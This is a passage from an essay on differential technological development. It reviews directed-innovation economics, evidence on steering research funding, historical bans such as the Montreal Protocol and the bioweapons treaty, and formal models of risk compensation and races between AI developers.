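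A tax alone would also push scientists towards clean research, because it shrinks the market for dirty machines. But it would have to be very high to both cut emissions and redirect research. With an elasticity of 10 and a discount rate of 1.5%, the initial tax would be 40 times as high as with a subsidy. Relying on the tax alone costs the equivalent of 1% to 3% of consumption, depending on the elasticity and the discount rate. If the elasticity (σ) is above 1.5 and the planner is patient enough, both the tax and the subsidy can eventually end.

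### How strong path dependence is

The tipping example assumes that discoveries in one field never help the other. In Acemoglu (2024), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, a lecture for his course at MIT, he justifies this by pointing out that better solar panels do little for coal mining. In general, though, a lead grows by itself only if

$$d\times\sigma_L>1.$$

The degree of path dependence, d, is one if past discoveries help only their own field and zero if they help both fields equally. The other term, $\sigma_L$, is the elasticity of substitution between workers in the two fields. It is above one whenever σ is.

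Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, estimated both numbers from car manufacturers' patents for 1986 to 2005. He found that d is about 0.19 and $\sigma_L$ about 2.73, so their product is only about 0.5. If these estimates are right, neither clean nor dirty car technology can lock the other out. When a subsidy ends, scientists return to whichever field has fallen behind its usual share, and the effect of the subsidy wears off. Donald (2025), in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, reaches a compatible conclusion with a model in which knowledge spreads between technologies. These spillovers let clean technology catch up and can make a "big push" by governments unnecessary.

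Without lock-in, a modest subsidy can still have a large effect if it is permanent. The estimates for cars imply that a permanent 10% subsidy for clean research would eventually raise the ratio of clean to dirty technology by about 72%. A government would therefore need a policy that future governments keep, rather than one that ends after 36 years.

### Who pays for protection from extinction

Someone who buys a solar panel gets electricity whatever happens to the climate, but protection from extinction is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay. Acemoglu and his co-authors mention inventions that are public goods, such as geoengineering methods that help the environment recover. They left these inventions out because profit-seeking scientists in their model would do no research on them, and concentrated on products that companies can sell.

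In the tipping example, this would mean a market size of zero for the protective field, so a 154% subsidy on its profits would add nothing. A government would have to pay the scientists directly or promise to buy what they invent, and it would have to keep paying because no private market would take over in year 36. The model's most attractive result, that a temporary subsidy can be enough, therefore does not apply to pure protection against extinction.

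Many protective technologies have some private buyers. Hospitals buy better ventilation to prevent ordinary infections, and companies buy computer security to protect their own data. A temporary subsidy might make these fields self-supporting. But companies would then develop what their customers want, which could be protection against seasonal flu rather than an engineered pathogen. Public money would still have to fund the protection that those customers don't buy.

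### What a government would tax

A carbon tax works because people can measure carbon dioxide emissions and because each tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from. People still dispute the price. *Distorted Innovation* uses a worldwide cost of $185 per tonne, which falls to about $26 if one counts only damage to the United States. But a government that settles on either figure can calculate the tax by multiplying it by the number of tonnes emitted.

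The equivalent for existential risk would be a tax on each project's contribution to the hazard rate. Suppose a laboratory's work adds a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction. With eight billion people alive, that is eight expected deaths. At $7 million per life, the figure Shulman and Thornley use for Americans, the tax would be $56 million. But superforecasters' and biosecurity experts' estimates of extinction risk from engineered pandemics differ by a factor of 140. If the true chance were lower by that factor, the tax would be $400,000. Counting future generations would raise both figures enormously. Laboratories could not plan around such a range, and courts would struggle to decide which estimate was right.

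Governments can require safety measures or tax something they can measure, such as AI chips, instead of taxing risk directly. But these policies also burden harmless and protective work. A tax on chips, for example, raises the price of the computing power that safety researchers use.

If no workable tax exists, policy must rely on the subsidy alone, and the danger continues during the transition. This continuing danger matters more for existential risk than in the clean and dirty model, where pollution can cause a disaster only above a known threshold, because an existential catastrophe can happen in any year. If the hazard rate stayed at 0.1% a year until protective technology took over, the 36-year transition would add 0.036 to cumulative risk, and starting ten years late would add another 0.02.

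### When protection complements the danger

Clean energy reduces pollution by replacing dirty energy, but much safety technology works alongside the technology that causes the danger. DNA screening is useful only if somebody sells synthetic DNA, and a method for controlling powerful AI is useful only if somebody builds the AI.

Acemoglu and his co-authors analyse this possibility in a variant of their model where scientists make machines either more productive or less polluting. Subsidies can still prevent disaster, but they have to be permanent, and they slow economic growth because they take scientists away from improving productivity. Cleaner machines never replace dirty ones, so productivity gains keep adding pollution that has to be offset.

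A rough calculation shows how large the permanent effort might be. Suppose machines again account for a third of income, and that putting all scientists on productivity would raise output by 2% a year, while putting them all on pollution would make machines 2% cleaner a year. Total pollution then stays constant if one third of scientists work on reducing it, and the economy grows by 1.33% a year instead of 2%. If we read pollution as the hazard rate, holding it constant would make catastrophe certain eventually. With half the scientists on safety, the hazard rate would fall by about 0.33% a year and the economy would grow by 1%. If the hazard rate started at 0.1% a year, cumulative risk would be 0.3 and the chance of survival 74%. This resembles Aschenbrenner's two-sector model, in which a one-time move of scientists into safety may only postpone the danger.

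Complementarity can also help, because when people need both a technology and protection from its risks, the market for protection grows as the technology spreads. For example, companies buy more computer security as more business moves online. This works only for protection that someone will pay for, so it gives more reason for optimism about online fraud than about extinction.

The clean and dirty model fits best where a safer product can replace a dangerous one, as when vaccine makers use non-viral delivery instead of engineered viruses. An earlier working paper of the same title, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2009), found that environmental regulation in the rich countries alone may be enough to avoid a global disaster if the clean and dirty inputs are close enough substitutes. Other countries have a reason to adopt a safer product if it is also cheaper or better. A country that develops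 a safety feature that only adds to costs may still need an agreement with the others, because they have no such reason to adopt it.

The clean and dirty model also leaves out dual-use research, because it assumes that clean discoveries never improve dirty machines. Spillovers that help a lagging protective field catch up would be welcome, but spillovers from protective to dangerous research could cancel part of a subsidy's benefit.

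### How far the market is from the best direction

*Distorted Innovation* examines how far the market's choice of research differs from the choice that would maximise welfare, rather than how to prevent a disaster. Acemoglu concentrates on two causes. One is harm that inventors do not pay for. The other is differences in markups, the amounts companies can charge above what a product costs to make. Researchers pursue high markups even when the public benefit is no larger.

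In health care, he estimates markups of 46% for companies that mainly provide prevention and diagnosis, and 170% for those that mainly provide cures. On these figures, the best ratio of curative to preventive technology is a little under half of what the market produces, and the resulting loss is about 5% or 6% of the value of health care. He describes all his estimates as suggestive, since both the markups and the parameters are uncertain. But if companies do underinvest in preventing ordinary diseases, pandemic prevention is also at a disadvantage, even without counting the risk of extinction.

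For energy, the size of the unpaid harm matters more. Let τ (tau) be the harm from an advance in the dirty field, as a fraction of what the advance adds to output. If markups are equal and the clean field does no harm, the best ratio of dirty to clean technology, compared with the market's ratio, is

$$(1-\tau)^{\frac{\sigma_L}{1-d\sigma_L}}.$$

Acemoglu sets τ at 0.13 when he counts only damage to the United States. The best ratio is then 44% or 57% of the market's, depending on whether he uses five-year or ten-year data. When he counts worldwide damage, τ is 0.94, and the best policy nearly stops dirty research.

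The estimates for cars give an exponent of about 5.7, so small differences in harm lead to large differences in policy. If a dangerous technology had the same parameters and a τ of 0.05, the best policy would reduce its weight relative to the safer alternative by about a quarter. If τ were 0.5, the reduction would be 98%. A tenfold error in the estimated danger, which is quite possible for existential risks, could therefore turn a mild preference into something close to a ban.

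### Steering for workers

Research that is good for survival may also differ from research that is good for other public aims. *Steering Technological Progress*, an early draft by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2020), examines how to steer innovation when technology threatens wages. It favours innovations that complement labour, that affect labour-intensive goods, and that help low-income workers. Its example is an intelligent assistant that makes people more productive instead of replacing them. By the standards of differential technological development, the same assistant could be dangerous if it helped people design pathogens.

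In the latest version of their paper, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that steering is worth more where social safety nets work badly. If a government can easily compensate people who lose from an invention, it has less reason to change the invention. As technology reduces the value of labour, the benefit of steering rises until a critical point, then declines, and the best policy shifts towards redistributing income. Steering also comes to focus more on human well-being and less on making workers productive.

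Redistribution cannot make up for extinction, because nobody would be left to compensate. The argument that compensation eventually replaces steering therefore does not apply to extinction. The closest alternative is a defence that works after something has gone wrong, such as a vaccine made in time to stop an outbreak.

### Can governments choose well?

Even when markets steer research in the wrong direction, governments may not choose a better one. Governments have often backed industries that failed, and the science writer Matt Ridley argues that they inevitably hamper innovation when they try to direct it. *Distorted Innovation* cites evidence that traditional research contracts from the US Defense Department have become less effective, while more open-ended support has produced more successful innovations. Recent Chinese industrial policy did not make companies more productive. But South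 Korea and Finland gained from supporting broad sectors such as heavy industry and chemicals.

Acemoglu accepts that governments could do worse than the market. He wants companies and scientists to keep choosing and testing ideas, while governments correct only the distortions they can measure. A carbon tax or a subsidy for clean research does not require officials to know which battery will succeed. He leaves aside other possible distortions, such as scientific fads, partly because it is hard to judge objectively whether a popular field deserves its popularity.

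This defence works less well for existential risk, because officials cannot reliably measure how dangerous a technology is. A government that subsidises DNA screening can point to orders that companies would otherwise have filled unchecked. But to choose between two approaches to building AI, it needs the kind of technical foresight that Acemoglu does not want policy to depend on. His position therefore supports broad funding for protective fields more than it supports choosing among potentially dangerous technologies.

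Path dependence makes it more important to subsidize the right technology. If a technology's lead grows by itself, a temporary subsidy can establish it permanently, whether it is protective or a dangerous technology that officials misclassified. Correcting that mistake would take another large subsidy in the opposite direction. If path dependence is as weak as the car patents suggest, research drifts back after any subsidy ends, whether or not the subsidy was a mistake.

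## Evidence on how far research can be redirected

A government or charity can try to change the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up one field or slowing down another. Economists have fairly good measurements of how much prices, markets and grants speed up research. The evidence on slowing research down is mostly a handful of historical cases, which are much harder to interpret.

Studies often report an elasticity, the percentage change in research that follows a 1% change in a price or in the size of a market. An elasticity of one means that research changes in proportion to the price or market size.

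### Energy prices and patents

When oil prices jumped in the 1970s, inventors quickly turned to energy. US solar energy patents, counted by year of application, rose from 10 in 1972 to 218 in 1975. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002), Popp measured this kind of response using American patents from 1970 to 1994. He also used later citations to estimate how useful the existing knowledge in each field was to inventors. His summary of this work, *Lessons From Patents* (2003), reports a long-run elasticity of 0.354, which means that a doubling of energy prices would eventually raise patenting in a typical energy field by about 28%. More than half of the effect arrives within five years.

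The solar boom was far larger than that. An earlier version of the study, Popp (1999), suggests one reason: people probably already knew how to make some of the new energy supply technologies, and high prices made it worth bringing them to market. A field without a stock of unused ideas would respond more slowly.

Patenting in most energy fields peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes this to diminishing returns. Inventors cited newer energy patents less often, which suggests that those patents were less useful for later inventions. If protective research follows the same pattern, a programme with a constant budget will make less progress each year.

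Higher fuel prices can also slow research on the technology that burns the fuel. Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, studied car industry patents from 80 countries. When companies faced higher fuel prices, including tax, they patented more electric, hybrid and hydrogen technology and less internal combustion technology. In his lecture *Green Innovation* (2024), co-author David Hémous explains that they could compare companies in the same year by giving each its own fuel price, an average across countries weighted by where the company had patented in the past.

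Hémous also separates the patents that make engines more efficient from the other engine patents. The efficiency patents show no clear response to fuel prices. The others have an elasticity of about −0.8, so a 10% rise in the price of fuel reduces them by about 7%. This is direct evidence that a tax can slow a harmful line of research, and it comes from an industry that sells to millions of drivers who notice what fuel costs.

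### Drugs and vaccines

In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Acemoglu and Joshua Linn used the ageing of the baby boom generation to measure how drug companies respond to market size. As this generation aged, the market for drugs that young people take shrank and the market for drugs that middle-aged people take grew, for reasons unconnected with science. A 1% increase in the potential market, meaning the number and incomes of likely users, led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs and 4 to 6% more drugs with an active ingredient that was new to the United States. Actual sales seem to rise by about 4% for each 1% rise in the potential market, so innovation grew roughly in proportion to sales.

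Other economists find a much weaker response. In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues measure market size by what patients, insurers and governments are willing to spend on a class of diseases. They estimate that the number of new drugs responds to market size with an elasticity of about 0.25, so doubling the market would add only about 19% more new drugs. If they are right, a government that wanted to attract research by promising to buy the results would need a far larger budget than the stronger estimates suggest.

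Companies also planned ahead. A drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval, yet drugs with new ingredients arrived when their markets were large or about to become so. Acemoglu and Linn conclude that research responds to changes in market size expected 10 to 20 years away. But companies can predict how many of today's 40-year-olds will reach 60 more reliably than whether future governments will keep a promise to buy vaccines in 20 years. A market that depends on such a promise may therefore attract less research than an equally large one that depends on demography.

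Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied three American policy decisions that made certain vaccines more profitable. In 1986 the government set up a fund that protected makers of some childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 it recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, began covering the full cost of flu vaccination. Each decision was meant to get more people vaccinated with existing vaccines, and none followed a scientific advance. Finkelstein compared clinical trials for the six affected diseases with trials for 26 others between 1983 and 1999.

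The policies added 1.2 to 1.3 new trials a year for each affected disease, about 2.5 times the earlier rate of 0.5 a year. The increase lasted to the end of the data, and after seven years regulators were also approving more vaccines for these diseases. Companies therefore seem to have tested vaccines they would not otherwise have developed, instead of only testing planned ones sooner.

The evidence that the policies encouraged new science is weaker. All six diseases already had vaccines, and more than half of the extra trials were for products that combined vaccines against several diseases. Finkelstein found no clear increase in animal tests or patents, though her data on both were poor. She also estimated that, for most of the diseases, the new vaccines mainly took sales from old ones.

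Attracting research this way is expensive. Each extra dollar of expected yearly sales led companies to spend about six cents more a year on research. At that rate, a government would have to add about $1.7 billion a year to expected sales to attract $100 million a year of research. That may be good value for vaccines people need anyway, such as flu vaccines, but it is much harder to justify for a stockpiled vaccine that will be used only if somebody releases the pathogen.

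Buyers can also attract research while paying less per dose. China negotiates large price cuts on new drugs and in return covers them through public insurance, which gives companies many more customers. *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) finds that this policy added 0.56 trials per disease per year relative to vaccines, which the policy did not affect.

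### Promising to buy what does not yet exist

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product before anyone has finished developing it. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. GSK and Pfizer, which supplied the vaccines, had already been developing them for rich countries, so the commitment probably did more to expand production and speed up delivery than to bring about the inventions.

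Governments made similar promises on a much larger scale during the COVID-19 pandemic. In July 2020 the United States agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised its vaccine. Regulators authorised it that December, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus. Government money also let companies expand production before they knew whether their vaccines worked.

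Neither case shows how much the promises changed, because there is no similar disease without a promise to compare. Every rich country would have wanted a COVID-19 vaccine anyway, and scientists had been working on mRNA vaccines for decades. The clearest lesson is that the last stages of development can go very fast when the science is ready and money is plentiful. A funder who wants the same speed against an unknown pathogen therefore has to pay for the early science long before there is a product to buy.

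### Public grants and private patents

Early science depends heavily on public grants, but their effect is difficult to measure because funders favour promising fields, where companies might have made discoveries anyway. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem by using an element of chance in how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards grants. The NIH ranks applications by score and funds them in order until the money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are about equally good, so a research area with more applications just above it receives extra funding by chance.

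An extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval from about zero to 5.3). Few of the patents were on drugs that reached late-stage trials. By the same method, $10 million produced 0.078 such patents, or about one for every $130 million.

Azoulay and colleagues found that about half of the patents concerned a different disease from the one the grant was for. This is good for medicine as a whole, but it makes it harder to advance one field relative to another, such as vaccine design relative to pathogen design. They did not sort the patents by danger, so their figure shows only that a funder has limited control over who benefits from the research.

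### What it takes to move a scientist

In Aschenbrenner's two-sector model, the planner moves scientists from consumption to safety research at no cost. Real scientists spend many years learning one subject and are reluctant to leave it. The economist Kyle Myers studied NIH competitions that set aside $2 million to $3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), he estimates that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million in grant money before changing the content of their research by 30%, much more than any common NIH grant provides. Moving 100 biologists that far would take about $400 million, though the money would also pay for their research.

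Myers compared applicants who won NIH funding with losing applicants whose proposals were equally good but who had worse odds because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and their work moved closer to the topic the NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four or five years.

Scientists cared much more about the topic than about the money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity between past work and the topic had about 100 times as much effect on whether scientists applied as being at the 80th percentile. Recruiting people who already work on similar topics is therefore cheapest. For protection against engineered pathogens, they may include people who know how to engineer pathogens, and hiring them could also reduce the danger.

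Targeted funding could still be worthwhile, given Myers's findings. In his 2018 working paper, he found that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about equal (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, 2018). The published version, Myers (2020), suggests that targeted grants may more than make up for their extra costs because more productive scientists pursue them. His estimates are for scientists with established careers. Students should be cheaper to attract because they have not yet specialised, but they take years to train. AI systems that do research may be cheaper to redirect than either group.

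Even when a funder pays enough, the money may raise salaries instead of the amount of research. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used American wage data to show that government research spending significantly raises scientists' pay, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. This happens because the number of scientists changes little when pay goes up. Goolsbee concludes that the usual estimates of research policy's effects may be 30 to 50% too high. If a programme appears to have increased research by 10%, the true figure would be about 7 or 8%.

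### Where the extra research comes from

Higher pay for scientists also raises costs for companies that receive no public money, so they do less research. This is displacement, where extra research in one field reduces research in another. Its effect on the hazard rate depends on which field loses the researchers. Suppose a programme brings 100 scientists into vaccine research. If 60 of them previously worked on antiviral drugs, protective research gains only 40 people. If those 60 had instead been working on making pathogens more transmissible, protective research gains all 100 and dangerous research loses 60.

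Displacement can therefore help or harm, and most of the studies can't tell which.

| Study | What it counts | What it shows about displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Popp | Each energy field's share of all patents | When one share rises, others must fall, but the losers are unknown |
| Aghion and colleagues | Clean and dirty patents in the car industry | Dirty research falls as clean research rises; other industries could also lose |
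| Acemoglu and Linn | New drugs for markets that grow or shrink | Cannot separate extra drugs from drugs that companies moved between markets |
| Finkelstein | Vaccine trials for affected and unaffected diseases | No break in the trend for unaffected diseases, so displacement between vaccines is unlikely |
| Azoulay and colleagues | All private patents related to the funded research | Suggests that companies do not fully cut back in related areas; unrelated areas could lose |
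| Myers | The work of scientists who win or lose grants | Winners publish more in total, but others may lose funding |

Displacement can also exaggerate the measured effect. If a company moves one trial from malaria to flu, flu gains a trial and malaria loses one, so the difference between them changes by two. This would be a serious problem for Finkelstein's estimate if companies had moved trials, but trials for the unaffected diseases kept increasing. She argues that a clinical trial mainly needs money and volunteers, and that drug companies can find both.

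Scientists are scarce in the short run. That may explain why Finkelstein found more trials but no clear increase in earlier research, and it would reconcile her results with Goolsbee's. Late-stage testing can expand quickly without taking much from other fields, but early research, which new kinds of protection need most, has to compete for the same few specialists until universities train more.

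### The technological completion conjecture

*Differential technological development* quotes Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, a precise form of the sceptics' view that somebody will build any feasible technology anyway. The conjecture holds that, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

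The conjecture is about capabilities, not particular designs, so banning one type of uranium enrichment would not refute it if another type worked as well. It also has no deadline, so a technology that nobody has built in 50 years is not a counterexample. Historical cases can show how long a technology was delayed, but not that a delay will be permanent.

Bostrom also explains why even fairly altruistic people might build something harmful. Suppose a technology gives its inventors a small benefit but does more harm to everyone. If each country expects another to build it anyway, each expects to suffer the harm regardless and may as well take the benefit. The belief that the technology is inevitable can therefore help cause it to be built.

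Simultaneous discovery is the usual evidence that inventions are inevitable. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. If Bell had given up, the world would still have had telephones at about the same time.

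The list is good evidence that one inventor's decision to stop often makes little difference. It is weaker evidence about what happens when many people stop, because the inventors on it were all trying to succeed, and usually no government was trying to stop them. It also leaves out discoveries that only one person was close to making.

The number of competitors matters a great deal. As an invented example, suppose each team working on a dangerous technology would take ten years on average, is equally likely to succeed at any time, and works independently of the others. The table shows the average wait for the first success.

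| Teams at work | Average wait | Average wait if one team stops | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 year | 1.1 years | 6 weeks |
| 5 | 2 years | 2.5 years | 6 months |
| 2 | 5 years | 10 years | 5 years |

If the hazard rate is 1% a year from when the technology arrives until a defence does, the five-year delay lowers cumulative risk by 0.05, and the six-week delay by about 0.001. Persuading one team to stop is therefore most valuable in a field with few researchers. In a crowded field, a funder would need an agreement covering most of the teams.

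### Ozone, cloning and biological weapons

Countries have sometimes reached such agreements. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies once used in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. Chemists warned of the danger in 1974, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to restrict production. Later amendments required rich countries to stop nearly all production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010.

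The Protocol restrained the use of a technology that already existed, and chemists still know how to make CFCs. It also had two advantages: companies could sell substitutes, and scientists could check compliance by measuring the air. When production of a banned chemical resumed in the 2010s, monitoring stations detected the emissions, researchers traced much of them to eastern China, and emissions fell. A laboratory that engineers a pathogen gives off no comparable signal.

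Many countries banned human cloning before anyone had done it, after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997. Nearly 30 years later there is still no confirmed case of a cloned human, even though Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys by a similar method. The bans and strong public disapproval probably partly explain this. But few people want a clone, and the method was also very unreliable, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts.

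Gene editing shows that this kind of restraint can fail when the benefits look greater. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, although most scientists in the field thought it was far too early to try. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. This may have deterred others, but punishment after the fact would be too late for a technology that could cause a catastrophe in a single use.

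Biological weapons are closest to the danger that Bostrom had in mind. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and a treaty banning the development and stockpiling of such weapons took effect in 1975, but it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its own programme, which became the largest in the world and employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty may still have reduced the number of countries that tried to develop these weapons, and so the number of places from which a pathogen could escape or be stolen.

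We can't estimate a success rate from three well-known cases, and in each one something besides the agreement made restraint easier. CFCs had substitutes, cloning had few customers, and armies found biological weapons hard to control. A technology that is cheap, useful and easy to hide would be much harder to restrain.

### Delay and prevention

Because Bostrom's strategy often needs only a delay, a ban can help even if it eventually fails. Suppose a ban has a 2% chance of failing each year. It then has an 82% chance of holding for ten years, 55% for 30 years and 13% for a century. It could be very useful while a defence is being developed, provided it doesn't slow the defence too. As permanent protection, it could be close to useless.

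The record so far does not show that any ban is permanent, and permanence matters when no defence is likely to arrive. A ban with a 9.5% chance of failing each year would still have a 5% chance of lasting 30 years. The absence of cloned people since 1997 therefore rules out very weak restraint, but it can't show whether a ban will last 50 years or 1,000.

### Protection without customers or tests

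The best evidence on speeding up research comes from drugs, vaccines and cars, which all have paying customers, while protection against extinction mostly does not. The vaccine study gives the most reason to hope that the results extend to such protection, because government policy largely creates the American market for vaccines. Governments recommend vaccines and, at the time of the study, bought at least half of all childhood doses. A government could create a market for better ventilation or protective masks in the same way.

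To redirect research, a government has to specify what it will pay for, and companies will then supply exactly that. Popp describes this happening with scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the smoke of coal power stations. Before 1990, American rules required most new stations to install scrubbers that removed 90% of the gas. Inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at cleaning, because nobody gained from going beyond 90%. A 1990 law then introduced tradable permits, which meant stations could make money from each extra tonne they removed. Inventors filed fewer scrubber patents after that, but the scrubbers removed more of the gas.

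Sulphur dioxide is easy to measure, but no trial can show that a vaccine works against a pathogen that doesn't exist yet, and nobody can test a method of controlling future AI systems on those systems. A funder can instead pay for progress on proxy measures, such as how many known virus strains a vaccine blocks or how quickly a factory can switch to making a new vaccine. The evidence from scrubbers suggests that researchers would improve those measures, whether or not the improvements would help in a catastrophe.

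The studies also count patents, trials and approvals, while Bostrom's strategy depends on when technologies arrive. Jones's equation for new ideas can be used to make a rough conversion from research effort to arrival dates. If λ is one half, doubling the research effort raises the flow of ideas by 41%, so a technology that was ten years away arrives in about seven. If rising salaries mean that a doubled budget buys only 1.7 times as much research, it arrives in 7.7 years. Two or three years could easily be enough to change whether a vaccine arrives before a pathogen tool, but not if the vaccine was already a decade behind.

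Some dangerous research can be easier to slow down because it lacks a market, which is also why protective research is hard to speed up. Few companies would pay for experiments that make viruses more transmissible, so these experiments depend largely on public grants. In October 2014 the United States paused funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and it lifted the pause in December 2017 after setting up a new review process. A funder can impose a pause like this without taxing anyone or estimating the hazard rate precisely. But the pause doesn't affect scientists who don't need that funder's money, such as those in a foreign laboratory or a secret weapons programme.

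## Races, offsetting behaviour and waiting to learn

In Aschenbrenner's two-sector model, a 10% improvement in safety technology lowers the hazard rate by 2.8% if everyone goes on working as before. But people may take more risks once they are better protected, which would cancel some or all of the safety gain. Economists call this offsetting behaviour, or risk compensation. Sam Peltzman drew attention to it in 1975 by arguing that American drivers had largely cancelled the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. A planner takes extra risks only when they are worth it for society as a whole, but companies and governments that compete with each other have weaker reasons to limit theirs.

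### How a developer spends a safety gain

Suppose a developer chooses how much of a risky activity, x, to do. The activity could be releasing more capable AI or running more experiments on pathogens. The developer gains log x, so each doubling of activity is worth about 0.7. The chance of a catastrophe is kx/B, where B is the level of safety technology and k is a constant, and a catastrophe would cost the developer V. The expected payoff is

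$$\log x - V\,\frac{kx}{B}.$$

The developer increases x until the gain from a little more activity, 1/x, equals the extra expected loss, Vk/B. This gives x = B/(Vk), and the chance of a catastrophe is then

$$\frac{kx}{B}=\frac{1}{V}.$$

The risk does not depend on B, so if V is 100, the risk is 1% however good the safety technology is. Doubling B doubles the developer's activity but leaves the risk unchanged, while doubling V halves the risk.

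This exact cancellation depends on the logarithm. If the developer's gain has curvature γ instead, the risk is proportional to $B^{1/\gamma-1}V^{-1/\gamma}$.

| γ | Effect on risk of doubling B | Effect on risk of doubling V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | doubles | falls by 75% |
| 1 | none | falls by 50% |
| 2 | falls by 29% | falls by 29% |
| 3 | falls by 37% | falls by 21% |

Here γ describes how quickly the developer's own gains diminish, which may have little to do with the γ of ordinary consumers. A company with a nearly unlimited market could have a low γ, and better safety technology would then increase the risk. A developer that soon has all the activity it wants has a high γ and offsets less of the safety gain.

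A cap on activity also changes the result, because raising B lowers the risk once x reaches the cap. Let V be 100 and k be 0.01, and suppose x can't exceed 2. When B rises from 1 to 2, the developer doubles x to 2 and the risk stays at 1%. When B rises from 2 to 4, x stays at 2, so the risk falls to 0.5%. The cap may be a law or a practical limit. Early improvements in aircraft probably increased the number of crashes, because they made people willing to fly at all. Later ones made flying much safer, since airlines have little to gain from flying recklessly.

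### Racing to be first

When several developers share the loss from a catastrophe, each takes too much risk even without a prize for coming first. Suppose three developers would each lose 100 in a catastrophe, and each gains log x. If they maximised their joint payoff, each would count the full loss of 300 and accept a risk of one in 300, for a total of 1%. Acting separately, each counts only its own loss and accepts a risk of 1%, for a total of 3%. Better safety technology changes neither total. Both are too high for society if the catastrophe would also kill people with no stake in the developers.

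A prize for coming first adds to the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between zero and μ, and chooses a safety level s between zero and one. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is one, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

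If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, each cuts its precautions until the better odds of winning no longer outweigh the added danger. The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. The table uses this formula and the formulas for better-informed teams, with μ set to one.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
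|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The risk rises with enmity between teams, with more information about capabilities and, in most cases, with the number of teams. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but the smaller its lead, the more precautions it drops to stay ahead.

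A high μ means skill matters more than corner-cutting, and it always lowers the risk. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest steering research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage. This is a form of differential technological development that doesn't require labelling technologies as dangerous or protective.

### When safety advances help in a race

Safety technology can affect this race in two ways. It can reduce how much speed a team gives up by taking precautions, or it can make a team that cuts corners less likely to cause a disaster, even if its precautions stay the same. The table shows the model extended to both cases, for two teams with an enmity of one and no information.

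| Size of the improvement | Risk if precautions cost less speed | Risk if cutting corners is less deadly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| A quarter | 33% | 63% |
| A third | 25% | 67% |
| A half | 0% | 50% |
| Three quarters | 0% | 25% |

Making precautions less burdensome lowers the risk because teams gain less by skipping them. If corner-cutting becomes less deadly, teams respond to the smaller penalty by dropping more precautions. Once it is a third less deadly, they have no precautions left to drop, and further improvement lowers the risk.

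Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and three co-authors that leads to a similar conclusion. Companies choose between safer AI and higher performance. If they are fairly cautious, a safety breakthrough lets them choose higher performance, and competition can cancel the whole gain in safety. If they are already so reckless that more performance is too expensive, any safety advance lowers the risk. Modeling Cooperation considers an increase in risk, as in the second and third rows of the last column, very unlikely in practice. Such an increase requires a safety advance that helps at every level of performance and a particular rule for who wins.

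*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states that can also wait. Each state learns over time, and in each period it can hold back, deploy a weaker but better-understood version of the technology, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. In an example where one state starts ahead and enmity is fairly low, both always deploy the most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17% per attempt. If that chance is above 20%, they can settle on never using it. A safety advance that lowered the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, while a further cut to 8% would make it less likely. Higher enmity never makes the race itself safer, but it does make safety advances more likely to help, because bitter rivals would use the dangerous version anyway.

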